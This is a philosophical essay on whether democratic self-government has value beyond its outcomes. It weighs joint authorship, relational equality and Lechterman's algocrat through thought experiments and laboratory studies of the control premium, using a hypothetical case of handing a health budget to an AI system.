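The patient might find the decision easier to accept if the budget were partly her own. Lovett and Zuehl argue in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* that in a working democracy it can be. They begin with a remark by Joseph Raz, who based instrumentalism on a theory of authority, that an autonomous person is "part author" of their life. He presumably says "part" because nobody chooses everything. Most people would rather choose a partner, a career or a home than have a lottery assign one, and not only because they would choose better.

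Lovett and Zuehl add that authorship requires causing something, not merely approving of it. If the lottery assigned someone the job she would have picked, her life would match her aims without expressing them. Liberal institutions let people shape their private lives by their own choices, and democratic institutions extend this to laws, taxes and public services, which nobody could sensibly choose alone.

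Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff doubt this argument. Citizens decide the law together, so each has a say over it but does not control it as she controls her choice of career. It is therefore unclear how having a say could make her the law's author. Lovett and Zuehl agree that she has no such control, and that no policy could express the separate wills of millions of people who want different things. They also reject the idea that the citizens together form a single agent, The People, with a will of its own. Such an agent might well be autonomous, but it is hard to see how its autonomy would benefit any particular citizen.

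They rely instead on joint intentions, using an account adapted from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Two people jointly intend to paint a house blue when:

1. each aims that they paint it blue together;
2. each has a plan for contributing, and the plans are compatible (one will do the front and back, the other the sides);
3. each is disposed to do their part just in case they think that the other will do theirs.

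When these attitudes bring about a blue house in the normal way, both painters are its authors, though neither controlled the colour. For larger groups, Lovett and Zuehl require only that most members meet the third condition. The phrase "in the normal way" excludes odd causal routes, such as a third party who keeps arranging the world to fit what the two painters want. So a budget system that predicted citizens' wishes and carried them out might give them exactly what they wanted without making them authors of it. Lovett and Zuehl reject lottocracy, in which a lottery selects the legislators, for a similar reason. Even if such a chamber passed the laws that everyone would support if better informed, the actual intentions of nearly all citizens would have no effect on those laws.

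Authors also need decent alternatives that they could have chosen together. American privates presumably shared the aim of liberating France, but they could not have agreed among themselves to invade Belgium instead, because anyone who tried to organise that would have faced a court martial. So the liberation was the generals' work in a way that it was not the privates', even though the privates did most of the fighting.

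The political example is Social Security, the American system of old-age pensions. Lovett and Zuehl ask readers to imagine that by 1932 many Democratic voters aimed to create it together, planned to do their part by voting for Franklin Roosevelt, and were disposed to vote for him if they thought enough others might. Roosevelt won, his party gained large majorities in 1934, and Social Security followed in 1935. If the voters' shared intention led to Social Security, they jointly authored it.

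This is a generous reading of the history. The party's 1932 platform promised old-age insurance under state laws, not a federal system, and many of Roosevelt's voters must have wanted above all to remove Herbert Hoover. An election combines dozens of questions, and the only intention all the winning voters share may be for their side to govern, so the theory fits a referendum on a single question better.

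### One voter in ten million

Suppose a country holds a referendum on spending more of its health budget on vaccines. Rosa votes yes, and yes wins by 5.3 million votes to 4.7 million.

Rosa's vote did not decide the matter, since yes would have won without it, and it was never likely to. If polls had shown only that the yes vote would be between 4.5 and 5.5 million, with every total equally likely, her vote would have made the difference at just one of about a million possible totals. So if an "author" is someone without whom the outcome would have been different, Rosa is almost certainly not an author of the vaccine policy, and neither is anyone else who voted for it.

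She is, however, one of 5.3 million people who meant to do something together and did it. Lovett and Zuehl argue that her vote was a partial cause of the result even though the result did not depend on it, just as every atom in a brick helps to break the window. One worry is that her authorship must be as tiny as her influence, which is why Benjamin Constant, the French liberal, thought the individual in a modern state was lost in the multitude. Lovett and Zuehl reply that her authorship depends on the influence of the intention she shares, and this intention settled the question. Sharing it with more people does not weaken it, since it won only because so many people shared it.

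This is less odd than it sounds. Thousands of Irish emigrants travelled home in 2015 to vote in the referendum on same-sex marriage, which passed by 62 per cent to 38. They must have known that their own votes were unlikely to decide the result. Many of them would say that they helped to change the law, and correcting them would be pedantic.

But Lovett and Zuehl's other examples, a jazz quartet and a marching band, fit their theory better than voting does. The clarinettist hears the drummer change tempo and follows. Rosa would not notice if a hundred thousand of her co-authors had stayed at home, and some of them would have voted yes out of duty whatever they expected the others to do, so they fail the third condition. The theory probably applies to many voters only roughly, and those voters have less of the good it describes.

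Kolodny and Jason Brennan also suggest a test case. If sharing authorship with millions of people does not diminish it, it seems that Rosa would lose nothing if the whole country voted on whom she should marry. Lovett and Zuehl answer that she would often lose such a vote, and could easily have lost even if she won, whereas people want secure control of their marriages. This is a good answer, but her authorship of the vaccine policy is just as insecure, because she could easily have been on the losing side there too. Being an author of the law is therefore presumably worth a good deal less to her than being the author of her marriage.

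Lovett and Zuehl accept that the 4.7 million who voted no are not authors of the vaccine policy. Estlund doubts that anyone has shown that democratic arrangements keep people from being ruled against their will, a hope he describes as a kind of Holy Grail. Lovett and Zuehl don't need to show this, because they claim only that authors gain something, not that nobody is coerced. They add that the losers have usually won other votes, and that policies from those victories are still in force. The losers may also be authors of a policy's general character. Britons who disagree about whether to give the National Health Service £190 billion or £200 billion may all intend it to exist. Permanent minorities get much less from self-government, and Lovett and Zuehl think that any honest theorist should admit this.

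What they say about the losers weakens the case of the citizens who refuse the budget system. If people can be authors of a policy's general character without being authors of its details, a country that still chose to have a public health service, and still set its total budget, would remain the author of a great deal while a machine divided up the money. Lovett and Zuehl similarly say that when a community's elders make the decisions but could easily lose their position if they became unpopular, the members are authors of the elders' rule but not of their decisions. In the health-budget case, the country could not take the power back for ten years, so the voters would be authors of the original grant of power but not of the budgets that followed. That is a real loss, but a smaller one than losing self-government as a whole.

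### What voters know

Lovett had found a problem with joint authorship before he and Zuehl published their defence of it. Authors have to know roughly what they are choosing and choose it for themselves. A graduate who decides between banking and philosophy, knowing only that one involves money and the other books, has barely made a choice. Lovett fears that most voters know as little about their options.

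He cites a 1954 survey in which fewer than half of Americans could name even one branch of their government. In an experiment by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, people chose which arguments about gun control to read. Most picked arguments for the side they already supported, rated them as stronger than other people did, and ended up with more extreme opinions. It is hard to call such people well informed even when they happen to be right.

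The evidence that voters take their opinions from politicians is more damaging. Gabriel Lenz studied repeated surveys of the same people, and his main example also concerns Social Security. Before the presidential debates of 2000, about 70 per cent of Americans favoured letting people invest their contributions in the stock market. George W. Bush supported this and Al Gore opposed it. After they debated it on television, almost all of Gore's strongest supporters who learned of his position adopted it, and Bush's supporters who had been against the idea became much more likely to favour it. David Broockman and Daniel Butler persuaded state legislators to write to constituents who disagreed with them. The letters changed people's minds, but those with more argument worked no better than those that mostly stated the legislator's position.

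If voters get their intentions from politicians, a law that expresses those intentions is largely the politicians' work. Lovett is inclined to say this even of people who follow their party as a sensible shortcut, because they would have followed it just as readily if it had been wrong. That seems too strict, since a patient who agrees to an operation on her doctor's advice has still made a decision, even though she too could have had a bad doctor. Lovett could answer that the patient has good reason to think doctors are reliable, whereas voters can see that half the country trusts politicians they consider badly wrong.

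Lovett does not think handing power to experts would solve the problem. When a central bank sets interest rates, the rates reflect the bank's will and not the public's. But if a policy does not really reflect citizens' will now, they lose less by giving up control of it, which weakens one of the main reasons against giving experts more power. In the health-budget case, probably few voters could say what share of the money goes to ambulances, so the citizens who refuse may be defending self-government they hardly have.

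They can reply that Lovett treats knowledge and independence as matters of degree. He cites Larry Bartels's estimate that in American presidential elections from 1972 to 1996, people's votes differed by an average of about ten percentage points from how they would probably have voted if fully informed. Random votes would have differed by about twenty. So the average voter was about halfway between guessing and full information, which is bad but not hopeless. A country can also improve its schools and newspapers, which might make its citizens better authors when they make decisions together, but only if they still have the power to make them.

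Lovett and Zuehl later added that parents may owe their adult children the chance to make their own decisions even when the children's aims are not truly their own. Likewise, we may owe democracy to citizens who will use it poorly. This could show that taking the budget away from them would be wrong, but it does not show how much having it is worth to them, which citizens who are thinking of giving it away need to know.

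### Achieving justice or receiving it

Some activities are worth doing for their own sake as well as for their results. Robert Nozick made this point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining an experience machine that could give people any experiences they liked. They would feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug in for life, and he thought one reason was that people want to do certain things, not just feel that they are doing them. But part of this reluctance may be attachment to whatever life one already has. When Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave, many preferred to stay.

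The patients saved by the health-budget system are real, so the system is less like Nozick's experience machine than like the "result machine" he also briefly described. The result machine produces in the world any result that its user would have produced. If the user would have written a novel, for example, the novel exists and people enjoy reading it, but the user did not write it. Since nothing about the novel is fake, anyone who would still hesitate to use the machine cannot be worried about illusion and must want to have written the novel themselves. Similarly, a country that handed over its health budget would have a thousand more living patients each year, but it would not have saved them in the way it would have by working out a better budget itself.

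Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, builds a case for democracy around achievement. He considers rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, alone or together, and argues that the most popular objections to rule by the knowledgeable do not apply to it. He objects instead that a people under such rule would not have an adequate opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement. He calls this the Collective Moral Achievement Objection, and it concerns a people rather than individuals. A person living under a perfect AI could still be brave or generous, but her country could not abolish an unjust institution after a long public struggle, because the AI would already have abolished it.

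This argument should make anyone uneasy, because justice matters to the people who lack it, and they have no reason to care who provides it. A perfect ruler would have abolished slavery in the British colonies long before Parliament voted to do so in 1833, and it would be monstrous to keep people enslaved for another century so that the British could have the achievement of freeing them. Similarly, a swimmer who asks the lifeguard to hang back so that she can make the rescue herself has stopped caring about the person who is drowning.

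A defender can reply that the example proves only that achievement matters far less than freedom from slavery, which nobody doubts. A decent swimmer is glad when the lifeguard reaches a drowning person first, though she may still feel later that it would have been good to have saved someone. The reply works, but the refusing citizens' motive is still a problem. We admire the people who campaigned against slavery largely because they were trying to end slavery, not to achieve something. Citizens who knowingly keep a worse budget so that they can go on trying to write a good one have a less admirable motive. The value of moral achievement seems to be a better reason for a people to keep some important decisions than to keep any particular one. Donahue's own wording suggests this too, since a country that gave up one budget might still have adequate opportunity for moral achievement elsewhere.

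In *Ruling together*, Kapelner (2021) argues that democracy's value lies in how citizens relate to one another rather than in its track record. In his view, democracy enlists citizens in a common project of ruling justly, in which they use their agency for one another's good. They establish justice for one another rather than merely living side by side under just laws, and Kapelner calls this the "service value" of democracy. He thinks that arguments from autonomy and from equality, including relational equality, cannot support a strong enough commitment to democracy. He also thinks service matters all the more because people in modern societies are vulnerable, since they depend so heavily on their fellow citizens.

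This lets the citizens tell the patient something better, that they did their best for her, as she did for them when she voted. People often care about this. A meal cooked by a friend means more to a guest than a slightly better one from a restaurant, even if the guest can taste the difference.

The patient can answer that a friend who cared about her would have ordered the restaurant's food if his own was going to kill her. If serving people means advancing their good, insisting on doing it in person when a machine would do it far better looks like poor service. Handing over the budget might be the greatest service the citizens ever did one another. In Kapelner's defence, looking after people has to be ongoing. A son who pays for an excellent nursing home and never visits has done something for his father, but he is not looking after him. Even so, the son should choose the nursing home if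 his father would die without it. Kapelner would probably agree, since he says that emergencies and other circumstances can outweigh the value of democracy.

Most uses of AI in government would hand over less than the ten-year grant. Donahue thinks his objection offers guidance on how to bring digital technology into politics, however good it becomes at finding the right answers. A climber can use a map and a guide and still have climbed the mountain, but not if the guide carries her up. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) draws the line at binding use. It argues that collective judgements people reach with the help of AI can show a public what it thinks, but that making them binding would be "profoundly disempowering". The paper also warns about AI advice, because people can normally withdraw the authority they give to experts, but few would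 feel qualified to resist a judgement that everyone regarded as superintelligent. A legislature might then keep its veto for decades without daring to use it, and it would be hard to call the laws its achievement.

### If one of these accounts is right

If even one of these accounts succeeds, the charge of fetishism fails. The refusing citizens could still be making a different mistake by valuing something good far more than it is worth. A man who neglects his children for his garden makes this kind of mistake, because his children matter far more than the garden, even if the garden has intrinsic value.

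These accounts don't show that *s* is large enough to justify refusing the budget system. Lovett and Zuehl write that in a society as unjust as ours there are weighty reasons to replace the legislature with an algorithm that would produce perfectly just laws, although they think something important would be lost. They are also open to the idea that a morally bad life is worse for being self-authored, and that self-government can be regrettable when people use it to make objectionable decisions. If that is right, citizens who knowingly chose a budget under which a thousand more patients died each year might gain nothing by being its authors. People also have to be alive to govern, so someone could believe that governing is part of living well and still vote to hand over the health budget.

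## Thought experiments: good despots, benign occupiers and perfect laws

In real countries, a change in who governs changes many other things, so it is hard to tell what people would lose if they lost only self-government. Philosophers therefore imagine cases in which the outcomes stay the same but who decides, or how, changes, and ask whether anything still seems to be missing. In *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, the political philosopher Anna Stilz (2015) writes that she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled her department's choice of a new colleague, even if the dean imposed the candidate she preferred. She would get the outcome she wanted, so her complaint seems to be about who decided. But she may also be worried about what the dean will do next year, and similar worries are hard to exclude from imagined cases about whole countries.

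### The good despot

In nineteenth-century Britain, people often said that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, called this a pernicious mistake. He granted for the sake of argument that the despot would make good laws, tax lightly and appoint the best officials, though he pointed out that this would take an all-seeing ruler with more time than any king has. But he argued that most subjects would stop learning about public affairs, because few people think hard about things they cannot affect. They would also stop caring about their country, because they would have nothing to do for it, and within a few generations the nation would decline. He thought the mild rule of Augustus had left the Romans too spiritless to rebel against Tiberius.

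These are all effects of despotism on character, and an instrumentalist can accept every one of them. Mill grants that a despot could make good laws, but not that the outcomes would be good overall, so most of his argument does not test whether self-government matters apart from its outcomes. The case would be such a test if the subjects stayed as lively as free citizens because the despot allowed a free press, local self-government and elected councils. Mill considered this despot too, and predicted that public opinion would sooner or later turn against the ruler, forcing him to crush it or give way and become a constitutional king. That is a reason to think such a despotism would not last, but it does not explain what is wrong with it in the meantime.

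Two of his passing remarks come closer. He complained that a despot's subjects live by "a will not their own", and that even under a liberal despot they would know he could take back their freedom at any moment, which made them slaves of an indulgent master. The second remark fits the republican theory of freedom, on which people are unfree if someone has unchecked power over them, even if he never uses it. Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, applies this theory to both "horizontal" relations between citizens and the "vertical" relation between citizens and their state. On this theory, a good despot's subjects are unfree however kind he is. A critic might answer that indulgent masters worry us only because they can die or change their minds, which is a worry about outcomes. But a slave whose master will certainly stay kind is still a slave, and few people would advise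 him to turn down his freedom if he could be just as comfortable without a master.

Mill did allow that, in an extreme emergency, a people could give someone absolute power for a limited time, provided that the recipient used all of it to remove obstacles to their freedom. The ten-year grant in the health-budget case would not meet this condition, since its purpose is to save lives.

### Relational equality

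A good despot also outranks everybody else. Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, denies that the value of democracy lies in autonomy or self-government, and appeals instead to relational equality, the ideal of a society without superiors and inferiors. Cox (2022), in *Democracy and Social Equality*, describes an example that Kolodny uses to separate rank from other advantages. A class of ascetic warriors runs a society. They distribute everything justly, and they give up enough comforts to offset any benefit they get from ruling. Everyone has what they are due, but Kolodny thinks the warriors are still obviously a superior class. He suggests that such hierarchies have to do with three features:

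1. Some people have more power than others.
2. Other people generally do what they say.
3. They have attributes, such as race, ancestry or wealth, that attract more consideration.

The first two features don't matter if the people who have them are firmly disposed to hold back out of respect for what others are entitled to. A bodyguard could overpower her employer at any time, but she isn't his superior if she is firmly disposed not to. This exception doesn't cover a despot, who uses his power every day.

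Cox agrees that people should relate to one another as equals, but he thinks unequal political power is at most a cause of social inequality, not a form of it. He thinks the real problem is that rulers can use their power to make other people treat them as more important. On his view, it isn't obvious that the ascetic warriors are anyone's superiors. The same is presumably true of a despot who lives in two rooms and queues at the bakery like everybody else. But the despot has the power to close the bakery, which makes it hard to believe that he isn't the superior of the people he queues with.

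Even if relational equality explains what is wrong with a good despot, the objection may have limits. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, compares it to the objection to paternalism. An adult can rightly complain if someone else makes her decisions for her, even if that person would choose better. Young children have no such complaint, because they would make serious mistakes if left to decide for themselves. Estlund thinks this exception depends on how bad a person's own choices are, and not just on how much better someone else's would be. So a reasonably competent people might have a complaint against a brilliant despot that a very incompetent people would lack. He presents this as a challenge to democrats, because voters' mistakes affect other people much more than private mistakes do.

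### The benign occupier

Mill meant his argument to apply only to countries he considered at all advanced in civilisation. He worked for the East India Company for most of his career, and he thought despotism a legitimate way to govern peoples he regarded as barbarians, so long as it improved them. Few people would now accept that exception, but it raises the question of what would be wrong with rule by foreigners who really governed well.

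The Western Allies' occupation of Germany after 1945 gives the case a realistic setting. *The Democratization Paradox* (2026) notes that people long regarded this occupation as an unqualified success, although scholars have recently been more critical of how the Allies dealt with former Nazis. Suppose that, instead of returning power to elected Germans, the Allies had stayed, held no elections, and governed exactly as well as the German governments did, with the same prosperity and personal freedoms. Most people would probably think the Germans still had a complaint in 1975. Relational equality can explain this complaint, since the occupiers would have had power over the Germans that the Germans did not have over them.

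Stilz removes this inequality. She imagines that in 2011 France overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, annexed Libya, governed it justly and gave every Libyan the same rights as other French citizens, including the vote. No individual Libyan would rank below any individual Parisian. Nor would each Libyan have much less influence, because one vote among 72 million is not noticeably worse than one among six million. She then supposes that France and Libya hold a joint referendum on the annexation and the French majority approves it. She still thinks the annexation is wrong, because Libya never had a separate say, and equal rights for individuals don't determine which group they should vote in.

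Stilz explains the loss by distinguishing two interests that people have in their institutions. As "takers", they want institutions that protect them. As "makers", they want to have created those institutions together and to see them as a shared project. She cites Lea Ypi, who argues that a fair political association requires agreement. Stilz herself requires only that most people freely affirm the association and that the state protect basic rights. She contrasts such citizens with Albert Einstein, who reportedly compared his relationship with his state to one with a life insurance company. Einstein would not mind if an equally just state annexed his own. Stilz admits that if most people were like him, the objection to a benign and reformed empire would be much weaker.

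Joint authorship explains this case less well. If the former Libyans agreed with the French about most policies, they would often be on the winning side and would share in authoring French law, but many of them would still want Libya back. The loss Anna Stilz describes is the loss of a particular "we". In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, she gives a smaller example in which the Navajo Nation is deciding whether its elementary schools should teach in English or Navajo. The decision affects textbook salesmen and English teachers outside the Nation, but she thinks only the Navajo have a claim to make it. If everyone affected had a vote, the Navajo could all take part, but the decision would no longer be theirs.

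### The coin

If a country settled every political dispute by tossing a coin, nobody would outrank anybody else, a point Arneson made about random procedures. The method would also be perfectly fair, since it would favour nobody's opinion. In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund used this example to argue that people must want more than fairness from democracy, because otherwise a coin toss would do as well as a vote. He concluded that democracy must also make better decisions than chance would.

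Estlund also describes democracy as "symmetrical subjection", in which nobody has legal power over anyone who doesn't have the same power over them. When a coin decides, nobody has such power. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, argues that citizens must obey some democratic laws, even mistaken ones, because obeying them is part of treating one another as equals. He writes that this authority depends on no one having more say than anyone else, rather than on each person having a positive say. He accepts that tossing coins and drawing lots also uphold political equality, so his argument may give them some authority too.

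Setting health budgets by coin toss would normally produce terrible ones, which is enough to explain why nobody wants to do it. To hold the outcomes fixed, suppose that for ten years the tosses happened to produce exactly the budgets the legislature would have chosen, so that the same patients lived and died. An instrumentalist would have to say that the country had taken a foolish risk but lost nothing by it. A believer in joint authorship would say that the budgets matched the citizens' intentions without expressing them. Kapelner, who thinks that citizens serve one another by ruling together, could add that nobody had looked after the sick. These seem to be real losses, though not vivid ones, perhaps because the case is hard to take seriously.

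### The legislative algorithm

The coin has no reasons for what it picks. Jake Zuehl (2016), in *Collective Self-Determination*, his doctoral dissertation, is the origin of a case without that fault. As Lovett and Zuehl tell it, a reliable deity writes a legislative algorithm, a program that turns current social conditions into perfectly just laws. A country could then change its constitution and replace its legislature with the program. Their argument that this would be a loss runs roughly as follows:

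1. The laws would be perfectly just, so the loss is not a loss of justice in the laws.
2. Everyone would be equally powerless, so the loss is not inequality of power between persons.
3. Something of value would still be lost.
4. So part of the value of democracy lies neither in its results nor in equality between persons.

The second step distinguishes the algorithm from the despot and the occupier. Both rulers have power that their subjects lack, so people who dislike their rule may only dislike having superiors. The algorithm is not a person, so people ruled by it don't have a superior in that sense.

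The argument needs three details to be more precise. First, the country must not be able to repeal the algorithm, or its citizens would still control the arrangement. Second, the citizens who adopt it would also bind their children, who had no vote, so the case is clearest a few generations later. Third, the deity must have no further part in it. A program that engineers could rewrite would give them the kind of power that relational equality forbids.

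Lovett and Zuehl use the same case against the republican theory. They argue that only agents can coerce, so an algorithm cannot, and people who value self-government only as protection against coercion would have no reason to regret being ruled by one. This argument is incomplete, because the police officers and bailiffs who enforced the algorithm's laws would still be people. But they would have no more discretion than honest officials have now, so it is hard to believe that they account for everything people would lose under the algorithm.

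Zuehl describes the loss in two ways. People who jointly control their institutions can see themselves as acting through them, somewhat as a person acts through an artificial limb. Their institutions can also express their values, which lets them feel at home in their society. Someone who lives in a beautiful house that somebody else furnished may have no complaints and still not feel at home.

Kolodny can avoid the conclusion by denying the third step, and he seems willing to. Lovett and Zuehl compare the algorithm to an old constitution that is very hard to amend, which Thomas Jefferson might have called government by the dead. The people who wrote it are no longer anybody's superiors. Lovett and Zuehl report Kolodny's view that such constitutions are objectionable, if at all, only because of their results. By that reasoning, nobody could object to an algorithm whose results were excellent.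 The position is consistent and not obviously wrong. Many people live contentedly under constitutions that none of their contemporaries wrote, although most of those constitutions also provide for a parliament.

Other egalitarians might be better able to object to the algorithm. Lovett and Zuehl describe Viehoff's idea that citizens can have a relationship like friendship, which is good in itself but would be spoiled by unequal power. They add that such a relationship is better when the people in it can shape its rules. If custom required friends to be unfailingly polite, two friends who enjoyed biting sarcasm would have a worse friendship, even though they were still equals. Similarly, the law largely determines what citizens expect of one another, and under the algorithm they could never change those expectations. This would explain the loss in terms of relationships, but the explanation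 would still rely on the value of authorship.

Joint authorship is also possible without equality. Mill favoured plural voting, which would have given educated people extra votes. Lovett and Zuehl think that citizens under his scheme could still form shared intentions and see the state carry them out, so they would have joint authorship despite their unequal votes.

### Whether democracy could become obsolete

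Theodore Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, replaces the deity's program with an imagined AI that he calls the algocrat. It has read everything ever digitised, including the literature on bias in that material, and it governs by its own judgements about justice and the common good. Instrumentalists may reply that present systems are biased, easy to hack and perhaps prone to manipulating people. Lechterman argues that if engineers could solve those problems, a consistent instrumentalist would have to think it morally obligatory to hand over power.

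Lechterman suspects that believers in relational equality could not resist the algocrat's rule either. They object to aristocracy partly because it treats some people as inherently wiser or worthier than others. But nobody would doubt that the algocrat was wiser, and it would not live among us or expect us to bow. If Lechterman is right, the two leading justifications of democracy imply that it would become obsolete once AI could secure much better results. That leaves people's interest in not feeling alienated from a social world they had no part in making. He thinks it unclear how much this interest matters, and says many people might trade it for a dramatic reduction in injustice.

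He also discusses proposals that would keep some influence for citizens, which help show what part of self-government people would miss. The physicist César Hidalgo has suggested giving each citizen a personal bot, trained on that citizen's opinions, to negotiate laws with everyone else's bots. The writer Jamie Susskind has described a "data democracy" that would draw on people's movements, purchases and searches as well as, or instead of, their votes. Both schemes would give citizens more influence over the law than the algocrat would. Susskind's version seems worse, since reading gossip, for example, doesn't express any intention about public policy. Hidalgo's citizens would at least have told their bots what they wanted. But as Lechterman points out, neither scheme leaves much room for people to change their minds by arguing with one another.

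### How far to trust the intuitions

These arguments depend on readers agreeing that something is missing, and not everyone does. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 31 per cent in Britain, 40 per cent in the United States and above 75 per cent in China. These people were comparing AI with the politicians they had, so they may have thought that something would be lost and accepted the loss. But the survey still gives some reason to doubt that everybody shares the philosophers' reluctance.

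People who do feel reluctant may not have fully accepted the story. A reader can agree to suppose that a despot is kind or a program is perfect and still feel the distrust that real despots and real software deserve. That distrust is sensible and hard to set aside for a thought experiment. Some philosophers think the algorithm is too fantastic to judge with any confidence. Lovett and Zuehl discuss old constitutions partly to answer this objection, because such constitutions exist. But nobody thinks an old constitution produces perfect laws, so people who resent one may resent its mistakes.

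The idea of perfectly just laws is also ambiguous about which decisions the algorithm would make. Justice may forbid a country to neglect its poorer regions, but it presumably doesn't settle whether to build an opera house or a velodrome. If the algorithm decided such things too, its choices would have no basis in justice, and citizens could fairly ask why they should not choose instead. If it left them to a parliament, the country would still govern itself in many ways, and citizens would lose less. Some of the reluctance may therefore come from imagining that citizens would lose decisions that perfect justice gives no reason to take from them.

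Readers may also prefer what they are used to. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for this bias in 2006. People who think it would be bad to change a quantity in either direction should be able to explain why the present amount is about right. If they can't, they are probably just attached to the status quo. Here the quantity is the share of public decisions that citizens control. Most people who would reject the algorithm would probably also reject weekly referendums on interest rates. They can explain that referendums take time and that voters know little about interest rates. But people who give this explanation are treating self-government as one good among others, which they may give up for better results, so it would be strange for them to refuse the algorithm whatever its results were.

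The citizens' refusal is harder to defend when the starting point changes. In another country, the algorithm might have governed for two hundred years when a reformer proposes a parliament, although everybody knows that a thousand more patients would die each year under the parliament's health budgets. Most readers would probably oppose the reformer. If they would also have opposed introducing the algorithm, they seem to favour whichever system is already there.

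One can reasonably treat the two changes differently. The reformer would take treatment away from people who now receive it, which many think is worse than failing to provide it. Citizens who had never governed would probably govern badly at first, as Mill's account of passive subjects suggests. On Stilz's theory, they might also have come to affirm the algorithm as part of their own shared project. She requires freedom to dissent but not full democracy, so they might lack little of what she values.

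To remove these complications, suppose that the new parliament would freely pass the same laws, and that the change would have no drawbacks. An instrumentalist must say that the citizens have no reason to make it. They would be like a woman whose trustee has always managed her money perfectly, and who can now take over the account without losing any of it. Some people in her position would leave things as they were, but many would want to run their own affairs, even though they had never done so and would make no more money by it. Mill thought that any real education leads people to want control of their own actions, and if he was right, the wish for self-government does not depend on already having it. Far fewer people would still want the parliament if it led to a thousand more deaths a year.

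## Laboratory experiments on paying to decide

The amount the woman with the perfect trustee would pay to take over her account measures how much she values running her own affairs. Economists have tried to observe such payments in the laboratory, but people who insist on deciding usually have other reasons too, such as thinking they would choose better or distrusting the person who would choose for them. An experiment has to remove those reasons or measure them separately.

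### The delegation game

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, did this with two tasks. In the first, each pair of participants in Zurich, a principal and an agent, shared a project. The principal started in charge and could hand control to the agent. Whoever was in charge chose between two versions of the project, one usually better for the principal and the other usually better for the agent. That person also chose and paid for a level of effort, which set the percentage chance of success.

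Each principal named the minimum effort she would require from her agent before handing over the decision. The agent had already chosen his effort in secret, and he took over only if it reached her minimum. Her best strategy was to name the effort at which she was indifferent between deciding herself and letting him decide, regardless of how hard she expected him to work. If the experimenters had just asked principals whether they wanted to delegate, the answers would have depended on those expectations.

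Her answers defined two lotteries. The control lottery had the payoffs and probabilities she would face if she ran the project as she planned. The delegation lottery had those she would face if the agent did exactly the minimum and chose his preferred version. In the second task, without knowing where the lotteries came from, she stated for each one her certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment she would accept instead. A computer then made a random offer. She got the offer if it was at least as high as her figure and played the lottery if it was lower, so misstating her figure could only hurt her.

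Because she had been indifferent in the first task, the values should satisfy this equation:

certainty equivalent of the control lottery + intrinsic value of deciding = certainty equivalent of the delegation lottery

If deciding had no value for her apart from its results, she would value the two gambles equally. Her attitude to risk could not explain a difference, since it affected her choices in both tasks. Concern for the agent could not explain it either, because she could also see what the agent would get from each gamble.

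Suppose a successful project pays a principal called Marta 200 points in her preferred version and 170 in the agent's, and a failed one pays her 100. If she keeps control, she chooses an effort of 50, which costs her 25 points and leaves her with an even chance of 175 or 75, worth 125 on average. If she cared only about average winnings, she would delegate to any agent whose effort was at least 36. But she demands at least 60, which gives her a 60 per cent chance of 170 and a 40 per cent chance of 100, worth 142 on average. Later, when she sees the two lotteries without being told how they arose, she values the control lottery at 120 points and the delegation lottery at 138. She therefore needed an extra 18 points, or 15 per cent of 120, to give up control. Economists call this a control premium, the expected payoff a person gives up in order to decide personally.

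The 69 real principals valued their delegation lotteries 16.7 per cent more than their control lotteries on average. Of these principals, 83 per cent valued the delegation lotteries more and 16 per cent valued them less, and the average premium was positive in all ten versions of the game. When the experimenters doubled all the payoffs, the premium roughly doubled, so people were not just paying a small fixed sum for the fun of choosing.

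The premium was also higher when the principal's and agent's interests were closer. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people enjoy a decision less when it goes against somebody else's interests. If so, the premium might be smaller in a case like the health budget, where keeping the decision leads to more deaths.

The premium does not seem to come from principals thinking they were luckier when in charge, because 91 per cent would pay nothing to roll the dice themselves. They are also unlikely to have misunderstood the trade, because they saw the two gambles side by side during the first task and could change their answers. The premium is smaller when measured by average winnings, which were only 7.1 per cent higher in the delegation lotteries than in the control lotteries. The gap in stated values was larger, probably because a principal in charge pays for her effort even if the project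 fails, which makes the control lottery less attractive to cautious people.

The experiment also cannot separate how much people enjoy being in charge from how much they dislike being under someone else. The joint authorship view depends on people valuing being in charge, while relational equality explains why they dislike being under someone else.

### Quizzes, strangers and coins

People may keep control because they overrate themselves. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, allowed for this by asking participants how likely they and a partner were to answer quiz questions correctly. Participants then chose whether to bet on their own answer to one question or on the partner's answer to another. By their own estimates, betting on themselves offered higher expected earnings in 56.4 per cent of choices, but they bet on themselves in 64.9 per cent. The average participant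 gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings.

Participants varied widely around that average. In a 2012 version of the paper, Owens and colleagues report that the most common premium was zero and that a little over a quarter of participants had a positive one. The partner only answered quiz questions and made no decisions for anyone. The experiment therefore measures a preference for relying on oneself, which a person could have without caring who governs.

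Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, use a simpler method. First, a participant makes ten choices between pairs of lotteries, while a computer adjusts one of the prizes until it finds two lotteries that the participant likes equally. The participant then decides, at a range of prices, whether to choose between those two or let a stranger choose. Since the participant likes both lotteries equally, the stranger cannot make a bad choice, and a person who cares only about results should pay nothing to keep the decision.

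The 1,422 people in the online experiments were willing to pay an average of 5 per cent of the lottery's expected value to choose for themselves. This is well below the 16.7 per cent in Zurich, but not far from the 7.1 per cent that Bartling and colleagues found in average winnings. About 54 per cent of people would pay to choose, 19 per cent would pay nothing either way, and 27 per cent would pay to have the stranger choose for them. The last group poses a problem for the view that using one's capacity to choose is part of every good life. Martha Nussbaum, who wants people to have the option of taking part in politics, could reply that these people had the option of choosing and used it to hand the choice over.

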